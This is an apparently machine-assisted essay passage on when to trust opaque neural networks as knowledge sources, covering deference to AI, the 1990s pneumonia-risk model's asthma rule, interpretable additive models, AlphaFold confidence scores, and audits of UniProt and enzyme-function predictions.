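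Language models are harder to assess because people ask them about everything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that these models hold a vast amount of information in their weights, and that people have already used them to create entire encyclopedias. Marchal and colleagues would base trust on demonstrated competence, openness to being proved wrong, and good intellectual conduct. For the argument about experts, a model would have to demonstrate competence field by field, because a high score in chemistry is little reason to trust it on tax law.

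### Experts and authorities

Some philosophers would call a sufficiently reliable network an *epistemic authority*, which is roughly a source that is much better placed than you to find the truth about some subject and can help you find it. A medical student might therefore be an authority for a patient but not for a surgeon. Lange cites Rico Hauswald's work to support the idea that some AI systems could be *artificial epistemic authorities*. If authority depends only on reliability and a better position, an authority does not need beliefs or any intention to communicate.

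Andrea Ferrario and colleagues disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show, however accurate their predictions. But they argue that a person who has properly learned to use such a system can form a *hybrid agent* with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

A store can use a thermometer without deciding whether it understands temperature, so a lack of understanding does not by itself rule out a network. But understanding helps when a case falls outside the record. The doctor who knew why children should not get tetracycline could tell when to break the rule. The idea of a hybrid also affects what evaluators should measure, because a chemist working with a network may do better than the network alone, by catching its mistakes, or worse, by overruling it when it is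 right. If a store offers the network to anyone, evaluators cannot assume that other users will do as well as the chemist.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, offers a way to avoid the dispute about words. It recommends treating AI systems *as if* they were human witnesses, as scientists use an analogy as a model, without claiming that a machine really testifies. Such an analogy is useful only if one knows where it fails, which is the issue in the fourth premise.

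### Does anything besides reliability matter?

Hill is willing to grant in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that the relevant difference is what the opaque part might do. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals. A biased human official will probably be biased in familiar ways, but a network may discriminate, and hide the discrimination, in new ways.

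This seems to me the strongest objection to the fourth premise, but it is a demand for a longer and more varied track record. Hill acknowledges that if there were one kind of opaque AI, and we had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as people, there might be no relevant difference. For a store, this means that a network's record applies to only one version. When developers retrain the network, the new version needs new tests, even if it has the same name.

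Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard more directly. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the plane's nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know about the single sensor, not just that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we should demand such design explanations from machines because they are often available, whereas nobody can give one for most human decisions. We can also change a machine's design, so we bear more responsibility for it.

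They add that some networks' conclusions do not rest on human-like reasons. Suppose a program that recognizes dogs depends on the quantity x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the color of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. An explanation in everyday terms could only approximate it, and nobody could verify that the approximation was faithful.

The Boeing case supports a weaker requirement than a full explanation of every output. Engineers had designed that system, so they could find the flaw in its design. A trained network's closest equivalents to a design are its training data, inputs and test results. A store can reasonably require all of these, although human experts do not have to list every book they have read.

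Four more specific differences between experts and networks are relevant to the fourth premise. These differences are less clear for the language models of 2026 than for a network that returns a single number.

**Follow-up questions.** A chemist who calls an impurity mutagenic can say what would change their mind, or learn that the amino group is shielded and reconsider. A classifier cannot do this, though a user can alter the input and see whether the output changes. Language models can take in new information, answer objections and point to evidence, so in this respect they now differ little from human experts. If the evidence is a published Ames test, the user can look it up, and it does not matter how the model came to mention it. But a model's answer to "How did you reach that conclusion?" is another output, and may not describe what produced the first one. A later section examines this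 problem in both people and models.

**Awareness of limits.** A good expert will say when a question is outside their field. A simple classifier gives a number for any molecule, so somebody has to add a separate warning for molecules unlike those it was trained on. Language models can express doubt or decline to answer, so Lange's complaint that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt is no longer true of them. A store would have to measure how well each model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy in each subject. Human experts' confidence needs the same check but seldom gets it.

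**Accountability.** An expert can lose a job or a license for careless advice, which is a reason to be careful, and anyone harmed by the advice has someone to hold responsible. A language model has no career to lose, so this difference still holds. A store can partly make up for it by naming an organization that answers for each network. Lange notes that a machine is free of some of the social and economic pressures that create conflicts of interest in human experts, although the company that trains it is not. Courts hold experts to account through cross-examination and other means, and the US proposal on machine evidence discussed below is an attempt to find a substitute for these.

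**Repeated errors.** If three independent experts are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 97 percent of the time. Three identical copies of a network with the same accuracy all make the same mistakes, so their majority is still right only 90 percent of the time. This also applies to language models. One model asked three times may vary its wording, and sometimes its answer, but every response comes from the same weights. Different companies' models are not fully independent either. Drexler observes that models from the United States, Europe and China agree on most factual questions, and takes this as a sign that they learned about the same world. It could equally mean that they learned the same errors from the same texts. Drexler proposes many competing stores, so that no single one can mislead everyone. One advantage of copies is that developers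 who fix an error can fix it in all of them.

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because accountability and independence matter as well as reliability. A store could deal with both without an explanation of how the network works, by naming who is responsible and by not counting copies as separate sources. With those additions, the argument supports admitting a network only for the kinds of question on which evaluators have tested it. The fact that people cannot explain themselves either does not justify admitting networks in general.

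### When the user disagrees

A user may have their own opinion about the question, and philosophers disagree about what to do with it. *Preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, holds that the authority's conclusion should replace your own reasons. The argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment can only make you right less often. On the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers for AI, the authority's conclusion is one strong reason to weigh along with your own.

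Suppose a network is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and a user is right 70 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, and before either gives an answer, yes and no are equally likely. In 1,000 questions, we would expect:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 630 | 270 |
| Network wrong | 70 | 30 |

The network and the user agree on 660 questions and are right on 630 of them, about 95 percent. They disagree on the other 340, and the network is right on 270 of those, about 79 percent. The odds that the network's answer is right start at 9 to 1. The user's agreement multiplies them by 7/3, giving 21 to 1, and disagreement multiplies them by 3/7, giving about 3.9 to 1.

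So the preemptionist is right about which answer to choose. The network's answer is more likely to be correct even when the user disagrees, and following it every time gives 900 correct answers. If the user followed their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements, the total would fall to about 800. Weighing the total evidence also favors the network's answer every time here, but with a different level of confidence. A user who ignores their own opinion will be 90 percent sure of every answer, which is too low when they agree with the network and too high when they don't.

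The difference is useful to anyone who can check some of the answers. Checking the 340 disagreements would find 70 of the network's 100 errors, while checking 340 questions at random would find only about 34. Users who stop forming their own opinions lose this warning, which is one reason to take seriously Lange's worry that experts who always defer will lose their skills. If the user's accuracy fell to 50 percent, the user would be equally likely to disagree with the network whether it was right or wrong.

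Sometimes the user should overrule the network. If the user has a test result of a kind that is right 95 percent of the time, its odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the network's 9 to 1, and the user's answer is about 68 percent likely to be correct. Lange gives four conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question is outside the field in which the system has been validated.
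- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. In practice, this is closer to preemptionism with exceptions than the name "total evidence" suggests. Users must also know what information the system used, which is difficult with an opaque network. A manufacturer can be sure that a network did not use an Ames test finished yesterday, but usually cannot tell whether it used a particular feature of the molecule.

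The calculation depends heavily on the user and the network making their errors independently. Suppose that the user learned from the same flawed textbook as the network and is wrong whenever the network is wrong. They now agree on 800 questions and are right on 700 of them, or 87.5 percent, so their agreement justifies slightly less confidence than the network's 90 percent accuracy does alone. Such dependence could easily arise in a shared store, because a user's opinion may come from an entry that the same network produced last year. The archigraph's record of what came from what would help, since it could show that two apparently separate sources are really one.

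### When one answer feeds the next

A general-purpose store also combines answers. To assess an impurity, one network might read a scanned laboratory report, a second identify the chemical, a third predict what it becomes in the body, a fourth predict whether that product damages DNA, and a fifth estimate a safe dose. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). For the whole chain to be right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

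Chains of rules have the same problem, as the Cyc example showed, and so do chains of human experts. But a person can read and question a rule or an expert's statement partway along the chain. An experienced toxicologist who received an absurd structure from a colleague would probably call to ask about it, while the fourth network would make a prediction for it. Checks between the steps can therefore make a chain much more reliable. If they caught and corrected four errors in five, the error rate at each step would fall from 5 percent to 1, and the chain would be right about 95 percent of the time.

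Independence is again a strong assumption. If the same network performs several steps, its errors may tend to occur together. The whole chain would then be right more than 77 percent of the time. But when it failed, several steps could be wrong in ways consistent with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

Something similar could happen to the learning module that Sukhobokov and colleagues propose. Once a network's wrong answer is in the store, the module will compare later entries with it. Further answers from the same network may agree with the mistake, and a correct entry from another source may look like the wrong one. To prevent this, the store would have to keep predictions separate from test results and carry the uncertainty of each prediction into everything derived from it. The archigraph's edges would let an editor find and withdraw all the entries that depended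 on a wrong answer, but only after someone had noticed the error.

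## The pneumonia risk model that was accurate and misleading

The argument for admitting a network without an explanation relies on testing it on new cases. In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which people with pneumonia would die. It did well on new cases, but the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients. Doctors would have used its predictions to decide who could recover at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and, for patients at low risk, safer.

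### Eight models and one test

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of the patients died. Each record contained 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built the models from 9,847 randomly chosen records and tested them on the other 4,352.

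One model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings. Another was a set of if-then rules that a program had learned from the records. The neural network was tiny by today's standards, with eight inner units and about 600 weights.

For each model, the researchers took the patients it rated safest and counted how many had died. Among the safest 30 percent, fewer than 1.5 percent had died, whichever model was used. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers looked at the safest 10 percent or the safest 60 percent. They would have needed about 450,000 patients, on average, to show that another model really differed from logistic regression.

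They had good reason not to rank the models by the share of patients classified correctly. In 1995, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had tried the rule-learning program on the same records (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The most accurate rules classified 90 percent of the patients correctly, but they labeled nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers then set the program to count a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The new rules classified only 45 percent of patients correctly, but they labeled 35 percent low risk, and only 1 percent of those died, which was about what the project's doctors wanted.

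### The asthma rule

Neither paper mentions the discovery that made the project famous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that one of the learned rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had followed the rule, they would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

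The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially good care, the network might recommend sending them home too. So the project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

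The learned rules were not much more compact than the network. Cooper and colleagues report an average of 204 rules per model, with 475 conditions in total. But a doctor could recognize the asthma rule as dangerous without understanding the other rules, whereas no single weight in the network represented a claim about asthma.

The project may not have given up much accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They report that on a second set of patients the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the models predicted severe complications as well as deaths. But logistic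 regression had scored 0.83 when trained on fewer patients, so something probably went wrong in the fit that scored 0.77. The learned rules scored 0.85, and the difference between their score and the network's could have been due to chance.

### Why the test could not reveal the problem

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatic ones had received the same intensive care. Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die with that care and 20 percent would die at home. A model that gives them a 5 percent risk will look well calibrated on the test patients. If someone corrects the figure to 20 percent, the model's test score will get worse. Collecting more records from the same hospitals would only make the 5 percent estimate more precise.

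The two percentages answer different questions:

- P(death | findings, usual hospital care) is what the records can show.
- P(death | findings, treatment at home) is what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home.

Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die in the hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this, but it would have been unethical. The researchers instead suggested a trial in which only some doctors had access to the predictions. The readable rule identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

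However, the 46 findings did not include the treatment each patient received, so people who knew how hospitals worked had to supply the intensive-care explanation for the rule. The pattern may also have other causes. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found fewer deaths among women who had asthma as well as chronic lung disease, and suggests that such patients may enter the hospital with milder pneumonia. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, by Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, found that asthmatic patients were younger than others and died at similar rates. If milder illness accounts for part of the pattern, some of the low risk is real and the correction should be smaller, though a doctor who notices the problem by reading the model may not be able to tell from it what the right number is.

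### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a *generalized additive model with pairwise interactions*, or GA2M. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts *p* into log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant β₀ is the starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one finding, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings and can be drawn as a colored map.

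Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. In a GA2M, the program learns the shape of each curve from the data. It fits the single findings first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of them is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

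A doctor can work through a prediction by hand. The starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of 10 percent. The age curve is flat at roughly −0.25 until 50, then climbs to about +0.35 by 86. If nothing else about an 86-year-old changes the score, the total is −1.85, or a 14 percent risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, bringing the total to −0.85 and the risk to 30 percent.

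Asthma has only two values, so its "curve" is one score for patients with asthma and another for those without. The new model had also learned the old pattern, so its score for asthma was negative. A doctor can set this term to zero, or make the asthma score positive to reflect medical knowledge. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not shift the overall level of risk the model predicts.

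The curves showed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because they too led to earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

Caruana and colleagues compared the GA2M with other methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The other methods included random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many small decision trees and are hard to interpret.

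| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison doesn't include the 1990s network, but Caruana and colleagues put its lead over logistic regression on these records at about 0.02, which would make it about as accurate as the GA2M. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also describes the new model as being as accurate as the best of the old networks.

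The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody is likely to check them all. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that matter most for one patient. This explains that patient's prediction but could leave a rare and dangerous term unnoticed. They also warn against reading the curves as causal. For instance, risk jumps at about age 67, and they can't tell whether this reflects retirement, a change of insurance or an accident of the data.

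### Readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build models like this one instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarizes her case. Rudin thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for data organized into meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure. With properly prepared data of this kind, simple models can do about as well as deep networks. A readable model also helps people find faults in the data, and fixing them can improve accuracy more than switching to a more complex method. An explanation added afterwards only approximates the model and may misrepresent it.

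Rudin would therefore allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only when nobody can produce an equally accurate interpretable alternative. Rudin and Joanna Radin suggest that such an alternative may always be possible, citing image-recognition networks that researchers made more interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

The pneumonia case supports the first part of this argument well. The odd heart-rate curve is the kind of discovery Rudin has in mind, and the readable model lost no measurable accuracy. But its inputs were 46 meaningful findings that doctors had already chosen. Photographs and long texts do not come as lists of such findings, so the case is weak evidence that a readable model is always possible. For a knowledge store, Rudin's rule at least puts the burden of proof sensibly on whoever submits an opaque network, who should first show that a serious attempt at a readable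 model did worse.

### London's case for testing

Caruana (2017) argues that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it can be considered safe for patients, even if it has learned from a million records and scores 0.95 on test data. Alex John London rejected that kind of requirement in 2019.

London first considers why we expect experts to explain themselves. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand, because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. London argues that medicine is not this kind of knowledge, though people have regarded it as such since ancient Greece. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had better evidence that the drug worked than for any theory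 of why it worked.

Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that they were wrong. Another theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, without the expected benefit. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not.

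Doctors' judgments are also often opaque. Patients differ from the people in clinical trials, so a doctor has to guess how age or a second illness will change a drug's effects. London describes this as relying on associations in the neural network inside the doctor's head, which nobody else can inspect. An advantage of a computer model is that people can measure its accuracy and improve it.

London concludes from this that accuracy should come first. If a less accurate model misses more cases of a disease, patients die for the sake of an explanation. London says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for those deaths.

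London replies that the network's predictions about asthmatic patients were correct. It predicted who would die given the care hospitals normally provided, and with that care asthmatic patients were at lower risk. A hospital could use such predictions to find patients for whom normal care was not enough. The mistake was to use them to decide who needed care at all. London would prevent such mistakes by approving each system for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. Before doctors used a system, researchers would test it in trials against existing practice and measure what happened to patients, and they would keep checking it afterwards.

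This diagnosis is correct, and it shows that London is not defending the kind of test the pneumonia network passed. Randomized drug trials test what happens when people take the drug, but the pneumonia researchers tested only predictions about hospitalized patients, not what would happen if any of them were sent home.

London's reply still underrates what the readable rule contributed. A trial might have exposed the problem only after asthmatic patients had been harmed, and a small one might have missed it. Reading the rule took almost no effort and put nobody at risk. London also suggests that even a simple system would have learned the danger of asthma if the records had included treatments. But if nearly every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records would have contained few who were treated without it, and those few might have been the least ill.

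London's warning that readable models can also mislead people is more convincing. A model might associate a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to the hospital. That association doesn't tell a doctor what to do, but someone who sees it displayed clearly could be tempted to treat it as a cause.

### Replies from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that aspirin and lithium are a good argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but they deny that accuracy should always come first. Some pathologists, for example, want a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they then examine themselves. These pathologists may care more about why the program flagged an area than about how often it is right.

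Their main objection is that an accurate prediction helps patients only if doctors use it well. People often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially when they find the program opaque. Suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on their own. They follow an opaque model that is right 95 percent of the time in 60 percent of cases, and a readable model that is right 92 percent of the time in 90 percent of cases. If they are equally likely to follow a model when it is right and when it is wrong, they will be right in 89 percent of cases with the opaque model and about 91 percent with the readable one.

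Real doctors might respond differently, and readable models could also make them too trusting. A later section describes an experiment in which clinicians saw explanations of a biased model. Only a trial can show which system is better for patients. London asks for such trials, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. London objects to always preferring the readable model, Hatherley and colleagues to always preferring the accurate one.

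Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, arguing that doctors' authority comes from a scientific method that looks for causes and tests them against evidence. Medical AI finds statistical correlations, however accurate, so they conclude that it cannot be an authority in medicine and should remain one of the doctor's tools.

This objection is compatible with London's examples, such as aspirin, which doctors used without knowing how it worked. Knowing that a drug relieves pain is a different kind of causal knowledge from knowing how it does so, and a randomized trial can provide the first without the second. The pneumonia network provided neither, because nothing in its data showed what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's treatment. The objection therefore applies to networks that learn only from records of past care, and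 it is much weaker once a trial has tested what happens when doctors act on a network's advice.

### One prediction, several questions

The asthma case shows that a network can be reliable for one use and not for another. A hospital that wanted to forecast deaths under its usual care could have relied on the network's test results, but those results gave an emergency room doctor no good reason to send an asthmatic patient home. The case does not show that a network needs an explanation before anyone can use it.

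This is a problem for a general-purpose store because hospital planners, insurers and emergency doctors would all be interested in an entry labeled "risk of death from pneumonia", and some would query it through programs that never display its documentation. A warning about unfamiliar inputs, like the one European regulators require for mutagenicity models, would not help, because asthmatic patients were well represented in the kind of data the network learned from and only the question being asked about them was new.

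The label should instead read something like "risk of death for adults admitted to American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, given the care they received". The store could also list the decisions for which someone has tested the network, and withhold the network's output from programs that make any other decision. This restriction would have protected asthmatic patients even if nobody had discovered the asthma rule. But it would also prevent a general-purpose store from answering most of the unforeseen questions it is meant to answer.

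## Protein databases that store model predictions

Biologists already run shared databases that hold far more predictions than experimental results. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape. Reading a protein's sequence from DNA is quick, but finding out what the protein does can take years in the laboratory. Two databases provide neural network predictions where experimental results are missing. The AlphaFold database stores predicted shapes, and UniProt, the standard catalog of proteins, stores predicted names. Users get confidence scores and a record of where a prediction came from, but no explanation of it.

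### Predicted shapes and two kinds of confidence

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* with the AI company Google DeepMind. The database contains over 260 million structures, most of which DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted from sequences in UniProt. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three deep-learning programs have divided the structures into domains, which are compact parts of a protein, and that the database now lists over 361 million of these. One entry can therefore combine the outputs of several opaque networks.

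The database includes low-confidence predictions for single chains, but the standard for complexes, in which chains fit together, is stricter. Han, Tsenkov and Venanzi, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, started from about 31 million candidate pairs and added only high-confidence predictions. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime mold protein that seemed to have no stable shape when modeled alone. When AlphaFold modeled two copies together, they intertwined into a stable fold.

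Each structure has two measures of confidence. The first, described in EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, gives every residue a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the distances between that residue and its neighbors would match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 70 indicate low confidence.

One of the database's examples is a protein that may protect the malaria parasite from the immune system. Its average pLDDT is 85.57, which could mean that every residue scores about 86, or that four-fifths of them score 95 and the rest about 48. A user can check this in the picture of the structure, where each residue is colored by its score.

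The second measure, predicted aligned error (PAE), estimates the error in how the parts of a protein are arranged. The PAE plot is a square with the residues listed along both sides. For any two residues, it gives the expected error in the position of one if the predicted and real structures were lined up at the other. Suppose the malaria protein has two domains. Low values within each domain and high values between them would mean that the shape of each domain is trustworthy but their relative position is not, even if every residue had a pLDDT of 95. EMBL-EBI's *PAE a measure of global confidence in AlphaFold predictions* therefore tells users to read the two measures together. Someone who looked only at the pLDDT colors might measure the gap between the domains and get a meaningless number.

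### How often high confidence is wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with X-ray data from protein crystals. Crystallographers use such data to map where a protein's electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms to the map. Comparing AlphaFold's predictions with these models would count any fitting mistakes against AlphaFold, so Terwilliger and colleagues made new maps for 102 proteins without using the published models. They used AlphaFold's predictions to make the maps, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold. The published models still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

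They also measured, in ångströms (Å), how far the central atom of each residue was from its position in the published model. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| | Median difference | Share over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

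pLDDT clearly separates better predictions from worse ones. But even at very high confidence, one residue in ten was more than 2 Å off, twice the rate between two crystals of the same protein. Some of these errors come from the placement of whole domains, which pLDDT does not measure. The researchers aligned whole chains, so a correctly shaped domain in the wrong place counted as an error.

Terwilliger and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by attaching the predicted side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the backbone, to the backbone of the published model. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 percent of side chains differed substantially from the published ones, and 7 percent clearly contradicted the map. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 percent. The researchers then looked at 733 residues named in the papers describing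 these structures, often because they mattered to the protein's function. Again, 7 percent contradicted the map, so the predictions were no better for the residues users are most likely to look at.

The sample was easier to predict than the proteins many users will encounter. In the sample, 86 percent of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 percent in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. The error rates for low scores are therefore based on few residues.

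How much the errors matter depends on what the structure is used for. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of about 1 Å may hardly affect a comparison between distantly related proteins, whose structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but could spoil an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a protein. The version of AlphaFold they tested also did not account for drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. A high pLDDT therefore does not guarantee that a structure is suitable for designing drugs, much as the pneumonia network's good test results did not make it suitable for deciding which patients to send home.

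A more recent review, *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, describes a slowly growing number of cases in which experiments contradict high-confidence predictions. AlphaFold also sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because most of the structures it learned from came from crystals.

A pLDDT score estimates how closely a prediction agrees with the experimental structure, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right. DeepMind found that the score was about as likely to be too low as too high. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted AlphaFold's scores for complexes into probabilities that the predicted contact between two proteins passes a fixed quality threshold. Their method, isotonic regression, uses complexes with known structures to fit a curve to the share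 of good predictions at each score, requiring only that the curve never falls as the score rises. The probabilities are easier to act on than the raw scores, but they may not hold for complexes unlike the ones used to fit the curve.

### Names from a language model

UniProt has a reviewed part, whose entries expert curators have written or checked, and an unreviewed part, whose entries software has annotated. In January 2026, the reviewed part had 574,627 entries and the unreviewed part had about 202.6 million (UniProt, 2026), so curators had reviewed fewer than 3 entries in 1,000.

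Much of the software applies if-then rules. For example, if a sequence has the features of a certain protein family, a rule may give it that family's name. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that one program that learns such rules from data gained 9,141 rules in an update and used them to make nearly 120 million predictions.

Users can look up the basis for these predictions, much as doctors could question MYCIN. Each annotation has an evidence tag, and clicking on it brings up the rule (UniProt, 2015). The forum discussion *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?* describes a protein that a rule had named after its type of enzyme. The entry's history also showed the protein's previous name.

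Where UniProt had only "uncharacterized protein", it now often uses a name from ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) is an interview with one of its developers, Andreea Gane, who compares the model to a translation program. It takes in the sequence of amino acids and produces a name in English. The process has several steps:

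1. The developers collected pairs of sequences and names from both parts of UniProt, and removed or standardized names that seemed unsuitable.
2. They trained several models on these pairs. Some also take in the name of the organism, which makes "capsid protein" more likely for a virus and less likely for anything else.
3. They combined the models' predictions. If a protein already had a name from an earlier version of ProtNLM, they replaced it only when the new name had a higher score.

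By mid-2024, ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins, according to Bateman and colleagues.

UniProt's evidence tags use standard codes that distinguish experimental findings from inferences and automatic annotations. Users can therefore tell a ProtNLM name from an experimental result and list all the names the model produced. UniProt (2014) describes a score that ranks entries by how well they are annotated and gives experimental evidence more weight than an equivalent prediction. But the tag on a ProtNLM name does not lead to a rule that a biologist could dispute.

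In 2022, the model's confidence in a name was not on the protein's page either. To see it, users had to run a separate program, which also showed the model's ten most likely names. Another program searched for the predicted name on the UniProt pages of the protein and its relatives. A match is some evidence that the name is right, but much weaker evidence if the relative's name was also predicted.

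Gane says evaluation is the hardest part, because a protein can have several correct names. When little is known about a protein, even a human expert may be unable to tell whether the model is right. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* tested this indirectly. The researchers expected that if ProtNLM made up names for completely unknown families, it would give members of the same family many different names. The names were mostly consistent within both unknown and well-understood families, although the two groups differed significantly. But consistency is weak evidence, because a model can give a whole family the same wrong name.

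### An audit of enzyme predictions

The strongest evidence about predicted functions comes from a different network, DeepECTransformer, which predicts the reaction an enzyme speeds up and labels it with a four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) number. The first part is a broad class of reaction, and the last usually identifies the exact molecule involved. The network's developers used it to label more than 450 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli* and confirmed three of the predictions in test tubes.

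de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of these predictions one by one against databases and published papers.

| Finding | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
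| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Same EC number wrongly given to many proteins | 126 |

In total, 37 percent were correct and 54 percent were wrong. But 121 of the correct predictions matched the EC number in UniProt, and most of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt that the network was trained on. Of the 290 predictions that a human had to investigate, only 3 were correct.

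The reviewers found many of the errors using knowledge of the whole organism. The network labeled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. The network predicted that another protein carries out a reaction already assigned to a known enzyme. When researchers disabled the gene for the known enzyme, the bacterium could no longer carry out the reaction, so the other protein evidently does not perform it.

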